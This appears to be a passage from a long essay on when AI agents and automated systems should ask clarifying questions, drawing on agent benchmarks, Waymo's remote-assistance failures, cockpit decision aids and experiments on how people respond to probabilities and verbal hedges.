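All these calculations start from the agent's own probabilities. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these probabilities with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and a model has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-4.1 rarely asked even though it had chosen the right piece only 53% of the time in the original games. GPT-5 directed its questions fairly well, asking on 22% of the turns where the original choice had been wrong and 11% of those where it had been right.

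A stricter rule for when to ask would not fix this by itself. When the researchers asked the models how likely each piece was to be the right one, vaguer instructions made the models less certain, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell sharply and the models' uncertainty barely changed. Often a model moved its confidence from the right piece to a lookalike. If the models had asked whenever their uncertainty was above the median, they would have caught 57–68% of their mistakes but also asked about 41–48% of the pieces they got right.

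The study also casts doubt on relying on users to correct mistakes. In it, 210 people judged recorded turns from these games, and one group saw only the model's usual messages, not the board. That group accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones, so they could not tell right choices from wrong ones. In the film example, answering immediately was worth 0.87 because the user would correct every mistake. If the user overlooked 78% of mistakes, answering immediately would be worth 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.22 × 0.8 = 0.68, and asking first would be better. People notice when an answer names the wrong film, but they may not notice when an agent edits the wrong file.

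### A published rule on asking

OpenAI publishes rules for how its assistants should behave, called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version, since revised, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

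This rule is closer to the value of information than to information gain, because it starts from the action rather than from how unsure the assistant is. It sets no limit on how much of the user's time a question may take, so the model has to judge that itself, and the benchmarks suggest that models differ widely in how they do so. Under this rule, whether to ask depends on the action the assistant is considering. Deleting the files is right under only one reading of "clean up", so the assistant should ask first. Moving them into a new folder suits most readings and takes seconds to undo, so the assistant has much less reason to ask.

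## When to ask and what waiting costs

The time lost to a question depends on how long the user takes to answer and what the assistant does in the meantime. A question about which files to delete takes little time if the user answers in five seconds, and much more if the user has gone to lunch. The calculations so far have mostly treated this time as fixed, like the 2 minutes in the calendar example.

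### Computing, waiting and redoing

Uncertainty can delay a task in three ways. First, estimating the uncertainty takes time. For example, sampling ten answers one after another takes about ten times as long as generating one, although running them in parallel avoids most of that delay. Second, if the program asks a question, it has to wait for a reply. Third, if it guesses wrong, it has to redo work.

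Suppose an assistant needs an hour to write a sales report. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants sales by region and a 30% chance that they want sales by product. The user takes 10 minutes to answer a question, and a wrong guess means starting again. The table shows how many minutes pass before the user has the right report.

| What the assistant does | If the user wants regions | If the user wants products | Average |
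|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at the start and waits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Asks at the start and works on regions meanwhile | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| Asks after 30 minutes and keeps working | 60 | 100 | 72 |
| Never asks, and starts again if the user objects | 60 | 120 | 78 |

Asking at the start and continuing to work is never slower than asking and waiting, if the assistant can discard the early work without harm. Asking halfway through is slower on average than waiting at the start, but this depends on how much of the early work the answer affects. If half of that work would be useful in either report, the average time when asking halfway through falls from 72 minutes to 66.

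### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this effect in AI agents. They expected an answer to lose value as the agent takes actions that depend on it, and wrote this as a limit:

Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The paper defines C(t) as the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Taken literally, this makes an answer worthless after one action if that action depended on the detail, because C(t) is already 1. The limit makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole task.

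The experiment used 84 tasks from the collection by Pu and colleagues, in which the instructions lack an important detail. Agents attempted each task with complete instructions, with incomplete instructions and no help, and with the missing detail arriving 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The researchers calculated these points as percentages of the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. The agents could not ask questions. The detail came in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", whether or not the agent had noticed that it was missing.

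This came to more than 6,000 runs, with three or four models per benchmark and three attempts at each condition. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task with one model. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

| Tasks and missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
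|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Office work, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

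On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal at 10% was almost as good as knowing it from the start. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and agents without further information produced JSON, a format for programs. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, a spreadsheet format, they used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

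The table shows a more gradual decline than the paper's abstract, which describes success as falling from 0.78 to the baseline after the 10% point. At 30%, success was 0.50, with about a quarter of the benefit remaining, and success reached the baseline only at 70%. With only 18 cases, the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a drop from 14 successes to 9. The tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 30% point also comes after the first.

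Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that it remains useful until about halfway through a task. They suggest that agents can partly make up for a missing input by exploring, such as by searching a database for the right table. But at 30% and 50% of the way through, the information's advantage on the tool-use tasks was only three percentage points, or about one extra success in 28 cases.

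The abstract also reports that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no clarification. That was true of clarifications about inputs on the tool-use tasks, but not of coding, where learning the goal 90% of the way through a run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can revise code it has already written. But some coding runs were only one action long, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, and timing may matter more than it appears to.

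Giving agents a missing rule partway through a task had mixed results. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they converted the existing figures and sometimes introduced rounding errors. On the coding tasks, receiving the missing rule helped no matter when it arrived. Success was 0.56 without the rule, 0.81 when it arrived 10% of the way through, and 0.68 when it arrived 90% of the way through.

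Late information also meant more wasted work. Gulati and colleagues measured what share of the actions taken before each message did not occur in runs with complete instructions. This share rose from zero at the 10% point to 21.7% at the 90% point on office tasks, and from 38.4% to 52.9% on tool-use tasks. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an agent that searches the wrong tables may still learn something useful about the database.

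The evidence for asking early is stronger than the evidence for any exact deadline. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found no significant benefit from information that arrived later than 30% of the way through a task. At 30%, they found a significant benefit only for goals and rules without which the task would fail. They also argue that timing depends more on the task than on the model, because different models completed similar sets of office tasks under each condition. But the results would also be similar if the same tasks were hard for every model.

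In a separate test, three models worked through 300 office sessions in which they could question a simulated user. The prompt stated that critical information might be missing and instructed them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming at 50% on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

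Gulati and colleagues conclude that these models ask about goals far too late. That seems likely, but the sessions can't confirm it because they used the office tasks, where learning the goal made no clear difference even at 10%. The standard for "too late" therefore comes mainly from the other benchmarks. GPT-5.2 also asked earlier and more often than Sonnet 4.5 but completed 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5, so the content of the questions may have mattered more than their timing.

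### The San Francisco blackout

In these experiments, every answer was instant and correct. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to get its answers from people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo did not have enough people to answer.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Agents give information or suggest a route, and the car does the driving. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. It also said the cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent replies. The confirmations at dark lights seem to have been an exception, since Waymo (2026) explains in a filing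 to California regulators that the cars wait until an agent responds.

According to the filing, lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual, replies slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

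The cars handled most dark traffic lights well. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at least three stalled cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

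The city also struggled to reach Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law requires robotaxi companies to have a line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives the deadline as July 2026, about six months after the blackout.

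### How a backlog grows

A small shortage of agents can cause long waits. Suppose a company's agents can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout raises demand to 25 a minute. The backlog grows by five requests a minute, so after half an hour 150 are waiting. A new request then waits 150/20 = 7.5 minutes for an agent, even though the agents can keep up with 80% of demand.

If requests then drop to 15 a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear. Throughout the hour, every unnecessary question delays all the later ones. One that arrives at the start takes an agent three seconds and delays each of the next 1,200 requests by the same amount, so the other cars wait an extra hour in total. A car that considers only its own delay will therefore ask too often in a blackout.

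A long wait can also make a question not worth asking. In the calendar example, a question was worth at most 7.5 minutes of the user's time. If a minute in the queue were as bad as losing a minute of the user's time, a 7.5-minute wait would cancel the benefit.

A real backlog can grow faster than this because stalled cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that images from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create longer delays than the shortage of agents alone, and that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car's request separately.

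City supervisors were more concerned that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gives a median one-way signal time of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second that distance adds is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the blackout an "operational management failure" and not an apparent fault in the cars' software. This is fair in that the cars did what Waymo designed them to do. But Smith questions the design. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith says, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one Waymo claims, which requires a car to reach safety without human help.

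### Letting the cars decide more

Waymo responded by having its cars ask fewer questions. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", as Waymo puts it. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

Context can reduce how often a car asks questions without lowering its threshold for acting alone. Suppose a car's camera detects no lit signal at a junction. Either the signal is dead, or the camera has missed a working one, perhaps because of glare. On an ordinary day, say one signal in 1,000 is dead and the camera misses one working signal in 10,000. The chance that this signal is dead is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001), or about 91%. If the car acts alone only when that chance is at least 93%, it asks. In a marked area where 90% of signals are dead,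 the same camera view puts the chance above 99.99%, so the car can proceed without asking.

A company could also reduce questions by lowering the threshold, but its cars would then accept more risk. Waymo describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now "refining" to match its current scale, which suggests that it may have relaxed the threshold as well as improved the estimate.

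Shared context brings a new risk, because an error in it affects every car at once. If the company forgot to remove the mark after the power returned, a car that failed to detect a working red light would calculate that the light was almost certainly dead. The mark therefore needs to expire, or the cars need to check it against the signals they detect.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so state law required drivers to wait. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed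 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car had stopped and asked the right question. The methods in the previous section would have counted this as a success, because most of them assume that the answer is true. In the calendar example, when the assistant is 75% sure that the user wants a meeting, asking is worth 5.5 minutes. If 5% of answers are wrong, the value becomes

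0.95 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.25 × 30 − 2 = 4.75.

The assistant should still ask, because acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.

Errors matter much more when one mistake can kill a child. Suppose driving on is worth +1 if the bus is not loading and −1,000 if it is, and staying put is worth 0. The car thinks there is a 75% chance that the bus is loading, and the agent is right 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

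(0.75 × 0.05) / (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 14%.

Driving on would then lose more than 130 on average, so the car should stay where it is whatever the agent answers. With these payoffs, asking is worthless unless the agent is wrong less than about once in 3,000 answers. Three independent "No" answers would also be enough, since they would lower the chance to about 0.04%. But agents who look at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

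Waymo pointed out in its letter to Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. A car's ability to catch bad advice probably depends on the type of advice. If an agent suggests a path blocked by a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But when a car asks whether a bus's signals are active, its own sensors have not settled the question, so it has less to check the answer against. It can still combine the answer with its earlier estimate, as in the calculation above, instead of treating the answer as certain.

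Two other questions in the report are whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the images arrived late. The NTSB is investigating the cause, and its recommendations will not be binding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo cars have also passed school buses because of a software fault, with no agent involved. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to make room. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault. In November 2025 it updated the software so that staying stopped for a bus takes priority over keeping out of its way.

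The Austin incident came two months later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after the update. The inquiry will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### Working while waiting

The simplest way for a software agent to reduce waiting is to do reversible work in the meantime. The report-writing assistant can draft the regional version while the user decides. A coding agent can make its changes in a separate copy of the project. The calendar assistant can reserve the time slot privately and send the invitations only after the user agrees.

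This works only if the default is harmless. For a car behind a school bus, staying put is the safe default, since the bus will leave in a minute or so. At a dark junction, staying put blocks other traffic and does more harm the longer the car waits. A developer therefore can't choose one fallback, such as "stop and ask", for every kind of uncertainty.

The fallback also needs a time limit. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks should remain safe if no agent responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar response to a lost connection. But in the blackout the connections apparently worked and only the answers were late, so a fallback triggered by a lost connection would not have helped. A car could start looking for a place to pull over once a request has gone unanswered for, say, 30 seconds.

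### Asking fewer people fewer times

Agents can also combine several questions in one message. If a user needs three minutes to recover from each interruption and one minute to answer each question, three separate questions take 12 minutes, while one message with all three takes six. But collecting questions delays the earliest one. The tool-use results suggest asking about the goal immediately and combining the questions about inputs soon afterwards, even if that means interrupting the user twice.

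When many machines send the same question, one answer can serve them all. Suppose the 150 waiting requests in the earlier example come from cars at ten junctions and are all about whether the lights there are out. Agents who answer 20 requests a minute need 7.5 minutes to reply to every car, but only 30 seconds to reply once for each junction.

If 5% of answers are wrong, an average of 7.5 cars will be misinformed either way, but with shared answers all the cars at one junction would be misinformed together. The company could use some of the time it saved to have three agents judge each junction and follow the majority. That would take 90 seconds and reduce the error rate to about 0.7% if the agents' mistakes were independent. Each car would still have to check for itself whether other traffic was clear, because that changes from second to second.

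If questions still arrive faster than people can answer them, a company can take some of its vehicles out of service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them or reduce the number of available cars. Acting early keeps the queue much shorter. In the invented blackout, a company that stopped the queue from growing after 10 minutes would have 50 requests waiting instead of 150, and a new request would take 2.5 minutes to reach an agent.

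Waymo made a similar decision when it suspended its service, but only about 55 minutes after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it did not immediately cancel trips or pause the service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. At a city hearing in March 2026, it told supervisors that it had since created a system for prioritizing problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how many agents it has per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster in an emergency.

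## How people use probabilities, hedges and commands

Unlike Waymo's remote agents, who advise a machine, most decision support systems advise people. The form of the advice affects whether people catch the system's mistakes.

### Status and command displays in the cockpit

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tail stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. Because these responses are nearly opposite, a pilot who mistakes one kind of stall for the other makes it worse.

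In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder published an experiment on software that helps pilots handle ice. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot. Another had a command display, which showed the response the pilot should make. The third had no aid. Both displays were right 70% of the time. The simulator also shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so the pilots had some evidence of their own.

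Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information they did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greatest with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but it doesn't specify which display these figures cover. Eight stalls in nine approaches would also round to 89%, so that figure may come from only a few approaches.

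If the figures are representative, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39% of cases, which is worse than no aid. An aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

Bragg and colleagues explain that a command display saves the crew from having to work out what to do from a diagnosis. Working it out also gives the crew a chance to notice a mistake. A pilot who reads "ice on tail" may realise that the shaking suggests ice on the wings instead, but one who reads "pull up" may act before thinking about where the ice is.

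A status display can still be wrong, and neither display showed how likely an error was on a given approach. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current advice. According to conference slides by Taylor, this display also showed how that confidence had changed over time.

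The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell when to doubt its advice.

Zhang (2025) studied how pilots decide where to divert a flight. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang argues that software should help with the steps leading up to the decision and recommend an airport only towards the end, if at all. The evidence for this comes mainly from qualitative studies with pilots.

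### When a command is better

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It first shows the crew where the other aircraft is, much like a status display. If the danger grows, it gives a command such as "Climb, climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The crew should respond within about five seconds. The systems on the two aircraft also exchange messages, so that if one commands a climb, the other commands a descent.

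Pearson (2016) recounts a 2002 collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems commanded the cargo crew to descend and the passenger crew to climb. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the cargo plane's path, told the passenger crew to descend. The passenger crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The cargo crew had followed a correct command, but it could protect them only if the passenger crew also followed theirs. International rules now tell crews to follow the system's command when a controller contradicts it.

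Probabilities would be a poor substitute here, even if the crews had time to read them. If each crew saw only a probability that climbing was safer, and each independently followed the system's favoured direction 90% of the time, they would move in the same direction in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of encounters.

The system also has better information than the icing aid, because it measures the other aircraft's position and doesn't have to infer a hidden cause from its effects. Bragg and colleagues recommend commands for urgent problems, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or the crew has more time. These criteria can conflict, as in a stall caused by ice, which is both urgent and dangerous to mishandle, and the most important factor may then be how often the command is wrong.

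### Lower trust and better judgement

Outside the cockpit, most experiments measure how much people follow advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

A warning can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. In the hypothetical example below, people who reject an assistant's answer find the right one themselves half the time.

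| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy if the assistant is right 70% of the time | People's accuracy if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 70% | 71% | 47% |
| A hedge on every answer | 70% | 50% | 67% | 49% |
| Hedges mainly on wrong answers | 88% | 40% | 75% | 56% |

Adding a hedge to every answer lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 20 points, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. It still improves people's accuracy when the assistant is usually wrong. Higher accuracy after adding hedges therefore doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

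In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's predicted answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. Each group of 20 people saw the predictions either alone or with one kind of extra information.

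| Information shown | Accepted the answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When shown probabilities, people corrected more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers, so their overall accuracy didn't improve. When shown the model's own explanations, they corrected more mistakes, rejected fewer right answers, and were more accurate than the model. A written explanation gives people an argument to check, rather than only suggesting how carefully to check, as a probability does.

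In a study of 100 people solving visual puzzles, accuracy was 25% without AI and between 54% and 61% with it, and no form of extra information was significantly better than the AI's prediction alone. People corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw probabilities and 16.2% when they read its explanations, but the differences between the displays fell just short of statistical significance. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. A verbal account of a visual pattern is hard to check, so people may miss an error when the explanation is fluent.

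### Adding a probability to a prediction

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger, preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. Participants read descriptions of real people and chose between two outcomes, such as a student passing or failing. They made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

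In the first experiment, 445 people saw no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with its uncertainty. The prediction made people much more accurate, and adding the uncertainty made them slightly more accurate still (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the uncertainty added about a quarter as much as the prediction did. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better, and they took no longer to decide.

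The second experiment tested different ways of showing uncertainty to 600 people. Some saw a single probability and others saw a range of probabilities, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a pattern of dots. Marusich and colleagues had expected ranges to work better than single probabilities, and dots better than needles, but neither choice made a significant difference. Everyone saw some form of uncertainty, so only the first experiment provides evidence that showing it helps.

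The uncertainty estimates were also better than a real product could guarantee. Before showing anyone the estimates, Marusich and colleagues checked against known outcomes that the estimates separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. They warn that poorer estimates might not help.

People may take on an AI's confidence without judging its advice any better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. The AI's certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did, and adding an explanation had no effect.

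### Learning to correct a biased number

People who use an assistant can learn from experience that its "90%" doesn't mean it is right 90% of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how quickly people learn this. On each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for one second and saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and then got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them decide.

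Li and Steyvers randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of the AI. Each version was right half the time. One gave reasonable confidence values, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and one was right more often when its confidence was low than when it was high.

| Version of the AI | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
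| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People initially accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. They still accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had learned to judge the AI better and not just to distrust it.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation for v, the probability that a person gives to the AI being right when it states confidence c:

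log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. After each trial, both values change in proportion to how surprising the result was. At a stated confidence of 50%, the second term is zero, so b alone determines the belief. At the start, people took "50%" to mean about 65%. By the end, they took it to mean about 13% from the overconfident AI and 92% from the underconfident one.

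The reversed signal was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people given it were right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these people had stopped using the number rather than continuing to trust high confidence, since their average w ended close to zero.

Designers should be cautious about leaving users to correct a poorly calibrated system. People in this experiment got feedback on every answer within seconds, but someone who asks an assistant about a contract may never find out whether it was right. A perfect judge could also have used the experiment's confidence values to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Users can learn from experience to subtract 20 points from an inflated number, but experience can't help them if a language model gives about the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

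In an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice.

### Simplified predictions

If people misread probabilities, a designer could show them less detail. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience to approve or refuse real loan applications. Each specialist made 50 decisions, ten with each of five kinds of help, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Three of the five kinds showed only whether the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment was above or below a threshold.

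| Help from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did best with the message about the 50% threshold. They were four points more accurate than with the full probability and took about three seconds less per application. Messages about the other two thresholds were no better than no help, so simplifying the number was not enough. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82%.

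Dreyfuss and Hoong explain the result by showing that specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, even though the AI had already used everything in it. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and the specialist dislikes something in the file and halves the odds. The specialist's estimate falls to 38%, so they wrongly refuse the loan. If the message shows only that the estimate is above 50%, the specialist might assume a typical value for such applicants, say 80%. Halving those odds gives 67%, so the specialist approves the loan.

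With the same numbers, the simplified message can lead to a worse decision when the specialist knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the applicant has just mentioned losing a job. Halving the odds is then justified, so the specialist would be right to refuse at 38% and wrong to approve at 67%. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for people with extra information, but their experiment tested only cases in which the AI had all the information the specialist had.

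The best threshold here was 50% because the specialists earned the same for a correct approval as for a correct refusal. Different payoffs would change the threshold, as they did for the calendar assistant, so Harrell's objection to built-in cut-offs also applies to simplified predictions.

Traffic-light colours also simplify a probability. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and marked each with either a decimal number or a coloured light. The table shows two emails for which the results differed. Markus and colleagues discuss both as cases where the AI ranked the right reply second.

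| Scores of the top two replies | Lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

For the first email, a red light may have put people off the right reply. For the second, two yellow lights made the replies look equally likely, so people had to read them, whereas with numbers the wrong reply scored higher. This explanation is uncertain because the emails also differed in difficulty and everyone saw them in the same order. Results with numbers and lights also differed on a third email, but Markus and colleagues could not identify why. Lights didn't reduce the effort people reported.

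The effect of a format may depend on which differences it hides. Marusich and colleagues compared formats that all showed roughly the same information, which may be why the choice between them hardly mattered.

### Hedges in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which are less precise than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

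| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance could explain the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" but not the fall to 4%. Readers almost always ignored answers marked "I'm not sure". If a model uses this phrase for answers that are 60% likely to be right, readers will discard many correct answers. Liu and Cohan found that the same phrase can also express different amounts of doubt in different tasks, so readers can't learn one fixed meaning for it.

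Kim et al. (2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

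Accounts of this experiment differ on whether people also became more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues say it found lower acceptance without better accuracy. The original paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose with first-person hedges, and the paper's exploratory analysis attributes the rise to less overreliance on wrong answers. That result supports hedging but doesn't show that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in the invented example, people can become more accurate by accepting every answer less often if enough of the answers are wrong.

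Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide based on the experiment, recommends first-person hedges as a possible way to reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with a product's actual users.

### When people and machines find the same cases hard

Even an accurate warning helps only if the person can use it well. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 80 easy cases and 55% accurate on 20 hard ones, and the person can tell which are which from its confidence. The person follows the AI on the easy cases and decides the hard ones alone.

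| Person's accuracy on the AI's hard cases | Correct if the person always follows the AI | Correct if the person decides the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 86 |
| 80% | 87 | 92 |

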